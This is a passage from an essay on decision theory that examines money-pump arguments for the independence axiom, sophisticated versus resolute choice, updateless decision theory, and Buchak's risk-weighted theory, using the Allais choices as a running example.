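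We can derive independence from these conditions. Suppose the rule selects L when the only alternative is M. For any lottery N and any p above 0, we can build a tree that leads with probability p to a choice between L and M, and otherwise to N. By consistency, the rule still selects L at the choice point, so the agent's behaviour produces pL + (1 − p)N when it could have produced pM + (1 − p)N. If the agent instead faces a single choice between those two mixtures, the attainable lotteries are the same as in the tree, so by consequentialism the rule must select pL + (1 − p)N here too.

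Hammond also shows that the rule's choices must reveal a complete and transitive ordering, and that any such ordering that satisfies independence meets all three conditions. He has to add continuity to get expected utility. Without continuity, an agent could maximise its chance of the best outcome and consider its chance of the second best only to break ties. That agent satisfies independence, but no utility function represents its preferences. The completeness result is also limited, because the theorem can't distinguish an agent that finds two options equally good from one that can't compare them and picks arbitrarily. Grilo (2026) points this out in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, a post about Hammond's paper.

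*Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* follows Cubitt's *Rational Dynamic Choice and Expected Utility Theory* (1996) in splitting these requirements into three principles: dynamic consistency, separability and reduction. Dynamic consistency means following through on one's plans, and reduction means treating a choice spread over several stages as a single choice among the lotteries it can lead to. We can match the three principles to the steps of the Allais pump.

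The agent pays the first fee because it applies reduction, multiplying 0.11 by 10/11 and treating the risky plan as an ordinary gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million. It could instead work backwards, valuing the choice point at 1.653, the value of B. The risky plan would then be worth 1 + r(0.11) × 0.653, or about 1.008, which is more than the safe plan, so the agent would refuse to pay. But it would assign two values to the same prizes with the same chances, 0.9901 if it learned the result all at once and 1.008 if it learned it in two stages. It would pay up to about $17,800 to learn the result in two stages, even if it had no decision to make in between.

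The agent pays the second fee because separability makes it compare A and B as if the 89% chance of $1 million had never existed. If it still counted that chance, it would value the safe plan at 1 and the risky plan at 0.9901, so it would keep A.

The naive agent pays twice because it accepts reduction and separability but gives up following through on its plans. Hammond's theorem shows that any agent that violates independence must give up at least one of these three, but not which one. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* concludes that independence is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding exploitation, since an agent could follow through on its plans and give up separability instead. The essay originally said that agents who predict their later choices and plan around them are also safe. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that they can still end up paying for something they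 could have kept for free, and the author accepted the correction.

### A pump for an agent with foresight

The pump Thornley had in mind charges the agent for avoiding a later trade. When the version in *Money-Pump Arguments* is applied to the Allais tree, the example agent starts with the safe plan, which guarantees $1 million. The trader announces that if the agent reaches the choice point, it may exchange A for B for free. Before the draw, the trader also offers to withdraw that option for $5,000.

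The agent can predict that it would accept the exchange, because it would then value B at 1.653 and A at 1. Refusing to pay therefore amounts to taking the risky plan, worth 0.9901. Paying gives it a certain $995,000, worth 0.995, so it pays. Refusing both offers would have left it with $1 million for certain, so it has taken a sure loss of $5,000, although it knew about every offer and correctly predicted its own choices. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* criticises Hammond's argument but gives a related one in the style of a Dutch book spread over time.

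Gustafsson designs the pump so that his argument doesn't assume that an agent will choose rationally after making a mistake. This matters because, if refusing to pay is irrational, the agent reaches the choice point only after making a mistake, and a critic might doubt that it would choose rationally there. Suppose that refusing is not irrational. Then the agent could reach the choice point without having made a mistake, and it would choose rationally there and take B. But then refusing leads to the risky plan, which is worse than paying, so refusing is irrational after all. The argument works because accepting the first offer ends the series. Some older pumps lack this feature and require an agent to trust its own later rationality even after it has behaved irrationally.

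Another reply is that the agent does the best it can. It can't make its later self turn down B, so it never had the option of keeping $1 million for free. Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational given the agent's preferences. But he blames the preferences, since nothing else stops the agent from turning down both offers.

The agent might also say that getting $995,000 when it could have kept $1 million is a different outcome from getting $995,000 otherwise. If it dislikes the first outcome enough, it won't pay. Gustafsson answers that we should treat two outcomes as different only if an agent can rationally prefer one to the other, and he argues that it is irrational to care about having passed up the free option.

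Showing that the preferences are irrational also requires a principle connecting them to the loss. Gustafsson assumes that rational preferences can't force an agent into irrational behaviour in any possible situation, however unlikely. So the argument applies even if the agent never faces the pump, and it doesn't predict how much money the agent will lose.

### Different versions of independence

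Gustafsson's pump works against agents that prefer one lottery to another but reverse that preference when both are mixed with a third. Some violations of independence are not reversals, and he finds that ruling those out requires more assumptions. In the table below, X, Y, Z and W are lotteries, and every mixture uses the same probabilities.

| Version of independence | What it rules out | What its argument adds to the basic pump |
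|---|---|---|
| Weak | Preferring X to Y, but Y mixed with Z to X mixed with Z | Nothing |
| Constant outcomes | Preferring X to Y when both are mixed with Z, but Y to X when both are mixed with W | A dominance principle |
| Strong | Preferring X to Y, but not preferring X mixed with Z to Y mixed with Z | Completeness, transitivity and a dominance principle |
| Biconditional | Any difference between how the agent ranks X and Y and how it ranks their mixtures with Z | The same as for the strong version, plus the principle that paying a fee makes a lottery worse |

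Even the basic pump assumes foresight, separability and a willingness to pay at least some small amount for what one prefers. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) shows that the weak version of independence, together with the other axioms, does not yield expected utility theory, which needs the strong version.

To get from the weak version to the strong one, suppose an agent prefers $50 to $40 but is indifferent between an even chance of $50 and an even chance of $40, with nothing otherwise. It should still prefer $49 to $40. By dominance, it prefers an even chance of $50 to an even chance of $49, so by transitivity it also prefers an even chance of $40 to an even chance of $49. This reverses its preference between the sure amounts, so the basic pump applies.

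The added assumptions matter for an agent that ranks gambles only by their worst outcome. It prefers $50 to $40 but is indifferent between an even chance of $50 and an even chance of $40, because either could leave it with nothing. This violates the strong version of independence. For the same reason, it is indifferent between an even chance of $50 and an even chance of $49, which violates dominance. The agent never reverses a preference in the way the basic pump requires, so the case against it rests on the dominance violation, and a defender of expected utility has to argue for dominance separately.

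The version of independence for constant outcomes matters because it covers the Allais choices. The example agent prefers B to A outright, so the basic pump is enough to exploit it. Another agent might make both Allais choices but be indifferent between A and B outright, and so violate neither the weak nor the strong version. Gustafsson's pump for such agents develops an argument by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa.

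The pump starts with a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent has an 11% chance of A and otherwise gets nothing, and the trader offers to replace A with B for $5,000. If it lands tails, the agent has an 11% chance of B and otherwise gets $1 million, and the trader offers to replace B with A for $5,000. An agent with Allais preferences accepts whichever offer it gets, provided the fee is small enough. Together, the two trades only switch which side of the coin can lead to A and which to B, so the agent pays $5,000 and its overall chances of each prize stay the same.

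Before the flip, the trader could offer to cancel the later offers for $2,000, and an agent with foresight would accept. The example agent values its position after paying at 0.303 and its position after the later trades at 0.300, so it pays. But it values its original position at 0.305, and it could have kept that position by turning down every offer.

The 2020 paper used a similar tree without the early offer. There, the agent pays for overall chances that it could have had for free, but it still comes out ahead on some draws, because B pays $5 million where A would have paid only $1 million. With the early offer, the agent loses $2,000 however the coin and the lotteries turn out.

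According to the dominance principle in this pump, replacing every prize in a lottery with the same prize minus a fee, while keeping the probabilities the same, makes the lottery worse. Gustafsson notes that Buchak, who defends Allais preferences, accepts an even stronger principle. So she can't object to this pump's use of dominance.

### Memory and separability

An agent can satisfy separability and still remember its past, although critics sometimes object that money pumps assume an agent without memory because it treats each choice point as if nothing had come before. At the choice point, the example agent can remember the draw, its plan and every fee it has paid. Separability requires only that it rank A and B by what they can still lead to, and so give no weight to the 89% chance that is now gone.

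The objection is right that Gustafsson's pump fails if the agent gives weight to that chance. The agent would refuse to pay the $5,000 and, on reaching the choice point, would compare A and B by the values of the original plans, 1 and 0.9901. It would then keep A and the full $1 million. Separability therefore has the same role here as the package principle in the Dutch book argument. It lets the trader split up something that the agent wants to value as a whole, and an agent that rejects independence may well reject separability for the same reason.

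Hammond thinks his consistency condition is "almost tautological". He argues that an agent at a choice point faces only the rest of the tree, and that what it would have recommended earlier no longer has any force. If it cares about keeping an earlier resolution, then keeping or breaking that resolution should count as one of the consequences. This argument is persuasive against an agent that cares only about what it will get from now on, but less so against one that cares about the whole spread of chances it faced at the start. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if attitudes to gambles are part of an agent's ends in their own right, its behaviour in these trees can't be shown to be irrational.

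Giving up separability still has a drawback. The agent must turn down B at the choice point, although it would value B at 1.653 and A at 1 if simply offered the two. Its only reason is that the earlier draw could have gone differently.

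## Can the agent protect itself by planning ahead or keeping to a plan?

The example agent can try to defend itself in two ways without changing how it values gambles. It can predict its later choices and plan around them, which is called sophisticated choice. Or it can pick the plan that looks best at the start and keep to it, even where it would otherwise choose differently, which is called resolute choice. Only resolute choice protects the agent from every money pump, and philosophers disagree about whether choosing this way is rational.

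### Planning around later choices

A sophisticated agent uses backward induction. It works out what it would do at the last choice point, treats that as settled, and moves back one step at a time to the present. The example agent reasoned this way when it paid $5,000 to have a free exchange withdrawn. That payment meets Gustafsson's standard for exploitation, because the agent knowingly paid for something it could have kept for free. It counts as a money pump even though the agent got what it paid for and never traded in a circle. An expected-utility maximiser wouldn't pay to have the exchange withdrawn, because it would make the exchange only if it already wanted to before the draw.

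The example agent will pay at most $9,900 per draw to avoid the risky plan, which limits its loss. In the comments on *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that a trader could take everything a sophisticated agent owns by charging it to change its later incentives, changing them back, and charging again. Another replied that this works only if the agent is wrong every time about which offers are coming, and that any agent loses money if it is always wrong. The first commenter conceded the point.

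Foresight also only partly protects agents with cyclic preferences, such as the academic who paid the dean a total of $60 to move from a full professorship to an assistant one, then to an associate one, and back to the full one. If the academic knows about all three offers, they can see that they would accept the third, so accepting the second would return them to the full professorship $60 poorer. They therefore stop after the first trade, holding the assistant professorship, which they prefer to the full professorship they started with.

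In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz presented a pump that works even on an agent who foresees the whole sequence of trades. Suppose the dean holds exactly three meetings and repeats any offer that the academic turns down. At the last meeting, the academic accepts whatever the dean offers, since no further offers will follow. Turning down the second offer would therefore only mean making one trade fewer, and the academic always prefers the contract that is one trade further on, so the academic accepts. The same reasoning applies at the first meeting, so the academic makes all three trades and loses $60.

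This reasoning assumes that the academic would still trust their own rationality after turning down an offer that they should have accepted. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz remove that assumption in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020). In their version, the dean first offers to go away for $20. If the academic refuses, the dean offers to swap the full professorship for the associate one. If the academic refuses that too, the dean offers to swap it for the assistant one. The academic would accept this last offer, but they prefer the associate professorship to the assistant one, so they would accept the second offer instead. If they refuse to pay the $20, they will therefore end up with the associate professorship. They would rather pay $20 and keep the full professorship, so they pay. *Money-Pump Arguments* extends the series of offers until the agent pays over $1 million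 to keep what it had. The example agent's preferences aren't cyclic, so this pump wouldn't work on it, but the pump that costs it $5,000 has the same design.

People with Ellsberg preferences would rather bet on an urn with known proportions of colours than on one with unknown proportions. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggested in 2009 that foresight, in the form of sophisticated choice, lets such people avoid dominated choices. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that it does not protect them from money pumps. Suppose someone draws a ball from each urn and announces whether the colours match before showing them.

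- If the balls match, a ticket on black from the known urn pays exactly when a ticket on black from the unknown urn does. The same is true of red, so the preference for the known urn disappears.
- If they differ, a ticket on black from the known urn pays exactly when a ticket on red from the unknown urn does, and the other two tickets also pay together. Anyone who still prefers the known urn for black must now prefer the unknown urn for red.

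So for at least one colour, the person's preference for the known urn will disappear or reverse whatever the announcement is. If they hold the known-urn ticket for that colour, they will later be willing to exchange it for the other urn's ticket, perhaps for a tiny bonus, and they will pay now to prevent that. The argument needs the premise that once an agent has learned something, its preferences depend only on what its options pay in the cases that are still possible. A resolute agent can reject this premise, which Elga and Gustafsson call Learning Elimination.

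### Keeping to a plan

The theory of resolute choice comes from the philosopher Edward McClennen, who set it out in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent evaluates every available plan before any uncertainty is resolved, adopts the best one, and carries it out without re-evaluating at each choice point. In the pump that costs the sophisticated agent $5,000, the example agent has three plans.

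| Plan | Value before the draw |
|---|---|
| Turn down both offers and keep A | 1 |
| Pay $5,000 to have the exchange withdrawn | 0.995 |
| Turn down the first offer, then exchange A for B | 0.9901 |

The sophisticated agent considers the first plan infeasible and chooses the second. The resolute agent adopts the first plan and follows it, so it keeps the full $1 million.

The same reasoning covers any set of offers that the agent knows about. It can always plan to refuse everything and keep the gamble it started with. A plan that guarantees a loss would leave it with the same gamble less some fees. The agent prefers more money to less, so it ranks that plan below refusing everything and never adopts it. It also keeps to whatever plan it adopts, so it can't end up with the guaranteed loss. It still makes some trades. If it starts with the risky plan, it will pay $5,000 to switch to the safe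 one, which it prefers, but it will not pay again to switch back.

The agent can also protect itself against unexpected offers. When an offer arrives, the agent can work out how accepting it would change the value of the whole gamble as seen from the start, including the branches that didn't happen. If it accepts only trades that don't lower that value, no series of trades can return it to its old position with less money. The proof is the same as for an agent that evaluates its whole portfolio, except that the portfolio now includes prizes the agent can no longer win.

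The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that it is reasonable to count those prizes. He held that a risk an agent has already borne can still matter to what it should do next. In one of his examples, a mother has a treat that she can't divide between her children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather flip a coin than choose. The coin lands heads, for Abigail, and the mother gives her the treat because Benjamin has had his chance. If only the remaining options mattered, the mother would want to flip again after every flip and would never hand over the treat.

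Gustafsson replies in *Money-Pump Arguments* that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat after a fair flip is a different outcome from Abigail getting it without one. If we describe the outcomes that way, the mother doesn't violate independence. I find this reply persuasive for the mother, so I think we can learn little about the example agent from her case.

The agent cares only about money and chances, and $1 million is the same prize to it whether or not a draw came first. Anyone who defends its choice of A has to say that the lost chance matters in itself.

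### Gustafsson's dilemma

Suppose the resolute agent reaches the choice point, where it can have B for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* examines six accounts of why it might still take A and rejects them all. The two most important accounts form a dilemma.

The agent might still prefer B and take A anyway. Gustafsson thinks this is plainly irrational, because an agent's preferences are supposed to cover everything it cares about. The philosopher David Gauthier defended such choices on the grounds that following the plan turns out better than never having adopted it. Here, the agent gets $1 million by following its plan and would have had $995,000 if it had paid the trader instead. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but is no longer a reason to follow it, because the agent is now choosing between A and B, and it prefers B.

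Adopting the plan may instead have changed the agent's preferences, so that it now prefers A and can easily turn down B. But Gustafsson says the agent has then escaped only by giving up the preferences that the money pump was meant to discredit. He adds that the original problem didn't include the option of changing one's preferences, and that doing so could be expensive. If the change cost the example agent the equivalent of $6,000, the agent would do better to pay the trader $5,000.

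He makes the same point about an agent that adopts a plan and then becomes unable to break it. Odysseus could have himself tied to the mast, but that was a different option from sailing past the Sirens untied. People who merely decide to do something can usually still do otherwise. Rabinowicz proposed a weaker form of resoluteness, in which the agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to break it. This doesn't protect the example agent, which prefers B and so would break its plan.

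The remaining accounts give the agent an extra preference for sticking to its plans or for not being money pumped, so that "A, as planned" and "B, contrary to plan" count as separate outcomes. Gustafsson rejects this, much as he rejects counting a missed free option as part of an outcome. He argues that any reason the agent had for its plan is gone, and that caring about an opportunity it has already lost is like caring about a sunk cost.

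Rabinowicz takes an intermediate position in *Money Pump with Foresight*. He accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute agent but denies that rationality requires resoluteness, because he thinks rationality applies to each action separately and not to a whole series. He also questions whether being exploitable proves that an agent is irrational. On that view, a sophisticated agent that pays the $5,000 may be acting rationally at every step and may not be open to any further criticism.

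### Preferences over whole plans

Thornley raised Gustafsson's dilemma in response to *On The Independence Axiom*. Its author replied that a resolute agent's preferences had always been about whole courses of events, so an agent that keeps to its plan neither acts against its preferences nor changes them.

This reply gets the example agent out of the dilemma as stated. Before the draw, the agent ranks the safe plan above the risky one, and at the choice point it can still rank A above B as the endings of those two plans. It would prefer B to A if someone simply offered it the two, but that choice has a different history, so there is no contradiction. The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* makes a related objection that Gustafsson's case against resoluteness itself relies on separability. That seems right about his claim that the agent "really" prefers B at the choice point, since this is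 true only if the lost 89% chance no longer counts. But he also gives a reason for ignoring that chance, which is that nothing the agent does can now affect it. Whether this is a good reason depends on what an agent can rationally care about, and a money pump can't settle that because the resolute agent loses no money.

The reply could be extended until no pattern of trades counted as exploitation. *On Money-Pump Arguments* imagines someone who pays $1 to move from one city to another, pays $1 to move back, and does this a thousand times. This person might enjoy the journeys, and the academic could likewise claim to have enjoyed moving from contract to contract. The example agent doesn't need that excuse. It ranks plans only by their prizes and the chances of getting them, and it rejects any plan that pays less in every case.

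A commenter on the essay raised the more serious difficulty that resolute choice depends on when the agent fixes its strategy. Suppose two copies of the example agent have the same memories of the world, the same money and the same choice between A and B, but one adopted its plan before the draw and the other came into existence just afterwards. The older copy takes A, while the younger one takes B. If the older copy ever treats the present as its new starting point, it will also take B, and the trader can charge it again.

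### Choosing a policy before any observation

Under updateless decision theory, an agent's plan doesn't depend on when the agent happens to adopt it. An updateless agent chooses a policy for what to do after each possible observation, as if it had not yet observed anything, and then follows it. It still learns from its observations, but it continues to care about the cases they have ruled out.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, concluded from this that expected-utility maximisation is "a mistake", in a 2022 comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*. His reason was that every argument for it that he knew of assumes that an agent stops caring about possible worlds once an observation has ruled them out. Hammond's argument for independence makes this assumption, since its consistency condition requires the agent to treat the rest of the decision tree as the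 whole problem.

The link between these ideas goes back to at least 2009. In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, published that year, Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, argued that independence fails for uncertainty about one's own place in the world, such as which of two identical copies one is. It might fail because, if both copies exist, what one gets can affect the value of what the other gets. For example, a left shoe for one is worth more if the other gets the right shoe. In the 2026 discussion, Dai recalled that another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, had extended the point to other kinds of uncertainty, and that the first write-up of updateless decision theory followed two months later. That write-up still used expected utility as a placeholder for handling uncertainty about mathematics, and Dai believes the question of what should replace it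 is still open.

Ignoring possibilities that have been ruled out can guarantee a worse result. One commenter on the essay described a perfect predictor that flips a coin and then asks the agent for $1, whichever way the coin lands. Suppose the predictor fines the agent $100 if it predicted that the agent would have refused had the coin landed the other way. An agent that considers only the side that came up refuses, because paying can't affect the fine. It would refuse on either side, so it always loses $100, while an agent with a policy of paying always loses $1.

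This is a good argument against separability, at least where such predictors exist, but not against independence, because an agent that ranks whole policies by their expected utility will also choose to pay. Another commenter made the general point that an updateless agent can obey independence when it chooses a policy, even if its individual actions seem to violate it. So updateless choice lets an agent with preferences that violate independence avoid exploitation, and the example agent could use it to keep A. But it doesn't give any agent a reason to have such preferences.

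### Does maximising growth violate independence?

*On The Independence Axiom* offers a different reason, drawn from ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with Ole Peters. It recommends that an agent maximise the rate at which its wealth grows over time, rather than its average wealth across all possible outcomes. For example, suppose a repeated bet adds 50% to the stake on heads and takes away 40% on tails. If the agent stakes all its wealth every time, its expected wealth rises by 5% a round. But over a long series it will almost certainly lose nearly everything, because a win and a loss together multiply its wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If it stakes a quarter of its wealth each time, a win and a loss multiply its wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, so over a long series it will almost certainly grow richer. Staking a quarter gives the fastest long-run growth, and the rule for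 choosing this stake is called the Kelly criterion.

According to the essay, an agent of this kind violates independence and is safe because it is naturally resolute. Several commenters disputed the first claim. In repeated bets like this one, maximising growth is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, which is ordinary expected-utility maximisation with a concave utility function. Such an agent also doesn't need to be resolute. The logarithm of its final wealth is the sum of the contributions from each round, so past rounds only add a constant. If it looks only at the future, it will still stake a quarter again, whatever has happened so far. Another commenter pointed out that the essay needed an example in which the agent would change its mind if it looked only ahead, but didn't give one.

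The author replied that the two theories differ when gains and losses are fixed sums that do not scale with wealth. A growth maximiser in ergodicity economics then values money linearly, while an agent with logarithmic utility stays risk-averse. For example, if each has $100 and can flip a coin to gain $60 or lose $50, the growth maximiser accepts and the agent with logarithmic utility refuses. The author concluded that the growth maximiser's preference between two gambles can change when the process shared by both gambles changes, which independence forbids.

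The commenter who had raised the objection was not convinced. They argued that the agent with logarithmic utility would accept the same flip if it had $10,000 instead of $100, and that the two agents behave almost identically over many small bets. When the bets are large, they said, treating money linearly risks ruin, which is strange for an agent that wants its wealth to grow. Another commenter thought the theory violates completeness instead, because it uses one scale for gambles that multiply wealth and another for gambles that add to it, with no common scale for comparing them.

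The author's last defence was that the agent cares about the process as well as the distribution of final wealth. Such an agent can rank two gambles differently even when they give the same distribution. Whether that violates independence depends on whether the process counts as part of the outcome, and the theory's supporters would have to say which before anyone could test it. There is no violation in the cases where the advice to maximise growth is most convincing, so those cases don't support the example agent.

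### When designers can fix the plan or the memory

Some of Gustafsson's objections are less serious for an AI agent than for a person. He doubts that adopting a plan can remove the ability to break it, but designers may be able to build software that can't depart from its plan. He would answer that this changes the decision problem, and that needing such a constraint still counts against the agent's preferences. Even if he is right, designers who only want to prevent losses can accept that. They can also install the constraint before any trader appears. In the Allais pump, a sophisticated example agent would itself pay for the constraint, because it could then keep to the safe plan.

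A fixed list of actions would not be enough, since nobody can foresee every offer. The designers would need to give the agent a general rule, such as accepting a trade only if it does not lower the value of the whole gamble as seen from the start. To apply that rule, the agent has to remember chances that no longer exist. When it chooses between A and B, it must know that it once had an 89% chance of $1 million, although nothing in its present situation depends on this. Some planning algorithms can keep such a record. If the agent loses the record, it takes B, and if it can predict the loss, it pays the trader in advance, as the sophisticated agent does. Someone who could insert a false record of an earlier draw could make it choose A instead of B.

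The designers must also decide when the plan begins. If the agent makes a new plan for each task, it ignores draws from earlier tasks. A trader could then sell it the safe plan in one task, wait for the draw, and sell it B in the next. The agent would pay both fees even though it was resolute within each task.

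## Can it be rational to care about the overall spread of outcomes?

An agent that keeps to its plans can avoid every money pump, but that doesn't show its preferences are reasonable. A defence of the example agent's Allais choices should explain what is good about them even when there is no trader to exploit the agent. Lara Buchak offers such a defence in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013).

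### A third judgement

To maximise expected utility, an agent needs to know how much it values each outcome and how likely each outcome is. Buchak argues in *Risk and Tradeoffs* that these two judgements don't settle what to do. Suppose one option guarantees something the agent wants a little, and another might bring something it wants much more. The agent still has to decide how much risk of a worse result it will accept for a chance of a better one. The function r represents that decision, which is separate from the agent's beliefs about the chances and its desires for the outcomes. Under expected utility theory, every agent must make the decision the same way, with r(p) = p. Buchak thinks rationality doesn't require a particular r, just as it doesn't require someone to like a particular holiday best.

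In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) gives the example of a worker who can take a dull but stable job, with utility 4, or join a start-up.

| How the start-up does | Probability | Utility for the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | 20% | 1 |
| Moderately well | 50% | 4 |
| Very well | 29% | 6 |
| Amazingly well | 1% | 7 |

The start-up has an expected utility of 4.01, so an expected-utility maximiser narrowly prefers it. A worker with r(p) = p² values it at 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10 and takes the stable job. A worker with r(p) = √p values the start-up at 4.88. All three workers agree on how good each result would be and how likely it is. On Buchak's view, none of them has made a mistake, because they pursue the same aims by different strategies.

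Buchak's theory still rules out some preferences. Since r never decreases, a higher chance of a better outcome can't make a gamble worse. She also proves a representation theorem from weaker axioms than those of expected utility theory. Preferences that satisfy these axioms determine an agent's probabilities and its function r exactly, and its utilities up to the choice of zero and unit, so r is as measurable as utility. But like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, hers describes a class of preferences without showing that they are wise. Her positive case mainly shifts the burden of proof to those who think that every rational agent must have r(p) = p.

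### Why diminishing returns are not enough

As with the two coffee drinkers, people can refuse for different reasons: one may have little use for more of the prize, and another may want to avoid the worst case. We can tell which reason someone has from their choices at different stakes, but not from a single refusal.

Buchak uses a 2000 result by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose someone would turn down a coin flip to lose $100 or gain $110, however rich they were. If a concave utility function explains this, they must also turn down a flip to lose $1,000 or gain any amount. The first refusal is justified at every level of wealth only if the utility of an extra dollar shrinks by about a tenth every few hundred dollars. At that rate, even an unlimited gain adds only a limited amount of utility.

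Hardly anyone is that cautious. The example agent isn't either, although it also turns down the smaller flip, which it values at −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −$47.50. If it has no other risks, it accepts any coin flip whose possible gain is more than three times the possible loss, so it would risk $1,000 to gain $3,001. Rabin's result is good evidence that people don't refuse small gambles because of diminishing returns, but it doesn't show whether their actual reason is a good one.

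### Can outcomes that exclude each other affect each other's value?

The main argument for independence that doesn't involve a trader starts from a difference between bundles and gambles. A left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right one, but a gamble that yields one shoe or the other never yields a pair. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that "no possibility of complementarity and the like exists" between the alternatives in a gamble.

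The economist Paul Samuelson doubted the axiom until 1950, when the statistician Leonard Savage persuaded him with an argument about bookmaking. Samuelson was soon more convinced by the point that the outcomes are mutually exclusive, and he made that argument in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (1952). Fishburn and Wakker recount this history in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*.

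HET Website's *The Early Debates* illustrates the argument with two travel agencies. One gives its customers a ticket to Paris and the other a ticket to London, and you prefer Paris. Suppose each agency has a 20% chance of giving you vouchers for London theatres instead of a ticket. The vouchers would go well with a trip to London, but you would never get both the vouchers and the London ticket, so the vouchers give you no reason to switch agencies.

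In the first Allais choice, the 89% chance of $1 million seems to be like the vouchers. The choice between A and B matters only if that prize doesn't come up, and then the agent doesn't have it. *On The Independence Axiom* suggests that a large prize in the other branch acts as a safety net and lets the agent take more risk. But people with Allais preferences take less risk when the other 89% pays $1 million. Also, a prize that they get only if they never reach the choice point can't make up for a loss there.

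Buchak has a better reply, which doesn't require one prize to add to the value of another. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, a man called Maurice explains his Allais choices by comparing the worst outcomes. When both options are long shots, he could end up with nothing either way, so he accepts slightly lower odds for a much larger prize. When one option guarantees $1 million and the other could leave him with nothing, he takes the guarantee. The 89% chance matters because, together with A, it guarantees the $1 million, and that guarantee is a feature of the whole gamble.

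Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, adds that an outcome and a whole gamble each have a fixed value to the agent, but part of a gamble needn't have one. She thinks that requiring it to have one would assume the point in dispute. The argument from exclusiveness therefore defeats only one defence of the Allais choices, on which prizes complement each other as a left and a right shoe do. A critic can still ask why an agent that will get just one outcome should care about the others. Before the draw, the agent can answer that its only options are spreads of chances. This answer is weaker at the choice point, where most of that spread is gone.

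The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives another argument for expected utility. He treats an agent's value for an option as an estimate of how well the option will turn out. The example agent values a $100 ticket on heads and a $100 ticket on tails at $25 each. Whichever way the coin lands, one estimate is wrong by 75 and the other by 25, so the squared errors add up to 6,250. An expected-value maximiser values each ticket at $50 and is wrong by 50 on both, so its squared errors add up to 5,000.

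Buchak replies that agents need valuations to rank their options, not to predict results. An agent that gives more weight to bad results will also care more about errors when the result is bad, so it will reject a score that treats all errors alike. She accepts as a drawback that her theory can't treat an agent's valuations as attempts at accuracy in the ordinary sense. Pettigrew's argument works only for someone who already thinks valuations should aim at accuracy in that sense.

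### Describing outcomes more finely

A defender of independence can instead accept the Allais choices and deny that they violate the axiom. HET Website changes the travel example so that each agency has a 20% chance of giving you a film set in Paris instead of a ticket. You may enjoy the film if you have just missed a trip to London, but resent your bad luck while watching it if you have just missed a trip to Paris. We can then count the film as two different outcomes, and likewise distinguish simply getting nothing from getting nothing after passing up a certain million.

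The disappointment would have to be severe. With the utilities used so far (0, 1 and 2), an expected-utility maximiser takes the certain million only if "nothing, with disappointment" has a utility below −9, which is more than nine times as far below plain nothing as $1 million is above it. If $5 million had a utility of 1.2 instead of 2, the threshold would be −1, but the disappointment would still have to outweigh the whole value of $1 million.

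Disappointment does not explain every case, either. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone near death who makes the Allais choices on behalf of their children. The draw will take place after the funeral, and the children will never hear about it. If this person still wants the certain million, the textbook would add a different feature to the outcome, namely that they ran a risk they could have avoided.

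Such responses bring back the complaint that the theory could explain away any choice. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* accepts this but replies that we often know what people want from other evidence. For example, players in a world chess championship want to win, and given that desire, the theory rules out some moves.

The textbook acknowledges another drawback. Von Neumann's way of measuring utility requires an agent to compare lotteries over any outcomes, but some of those lotteries are impossible once we describe outcomes finely. In Machina's example of the mother with one treat, "Abigail gets the treat without a coin flip" can't be a prize in a coin flip. An agent can hardly have preferences about such a lottery, so the theorem no longer gives a reason to maximise expected utility.

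In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed a limit on redescription. We may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson applied the same rule to the agent that resented missing a free option. With this rule, the axiom again excludes some preferences, because an agent cannot escape criticism by pointing to a difference that nobody has reason to care about.

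But the rule doesn't settle whether the Allais choices violate independence. If it is rational to care about having run an avoidable risk, then winning nothing after turning down a sure prize is a different outcome from winning nothing when every option was risky, and the choices satisfy the axiom. Otherwise, they violate it. The axiom doesn't determine what it is rational to care about, so we have to decide that before we can apply it.

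Buchak argues that redescription can't capture her agents anyway. If we may split outcomes without limit, almost any utilities and probabilities will fit an agent's choices. She had argued in her book that no consistent set of utilities will fit those choices if we limit the splitting, but Pettigrew then found one. His method divides each outcome's contribution to the gamble's value by the outcome's probability. The table shows the results for a gamble that an agent with r(p) = p² values at 4.14.

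| Outcome | Probability | Original utility | New utility | New utility if we first subtract 5 from every original utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.3 | 3 | 5.1 | −3.4 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Best | 0.4 | 6 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

The new utilities in the fourth column have an expected value of 4.14, but the best outcome has the lowest new utility. If we subtract 5 from every original utility, the best outcome gets the highest new utility instead, even though the subtraction only moves the zero of the scale and shouldn't affect what the agent prefers. Pettigrew's numbers therefore reproduce the agent's choices, but we can't tell from them which outcomes it wants more.

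### Turning down free information

Savage's sure-thing principle is close to independence. He illustrated it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before an election. The businessman would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would, so Savage concluded that he should buy without waiting for the result. The example agent violates this principle. It would choose B if it knew that it had reached the choice point, and it wouldn't care which it had chosen if it knew that it hadn't, but it chooses A when it doesn't know.

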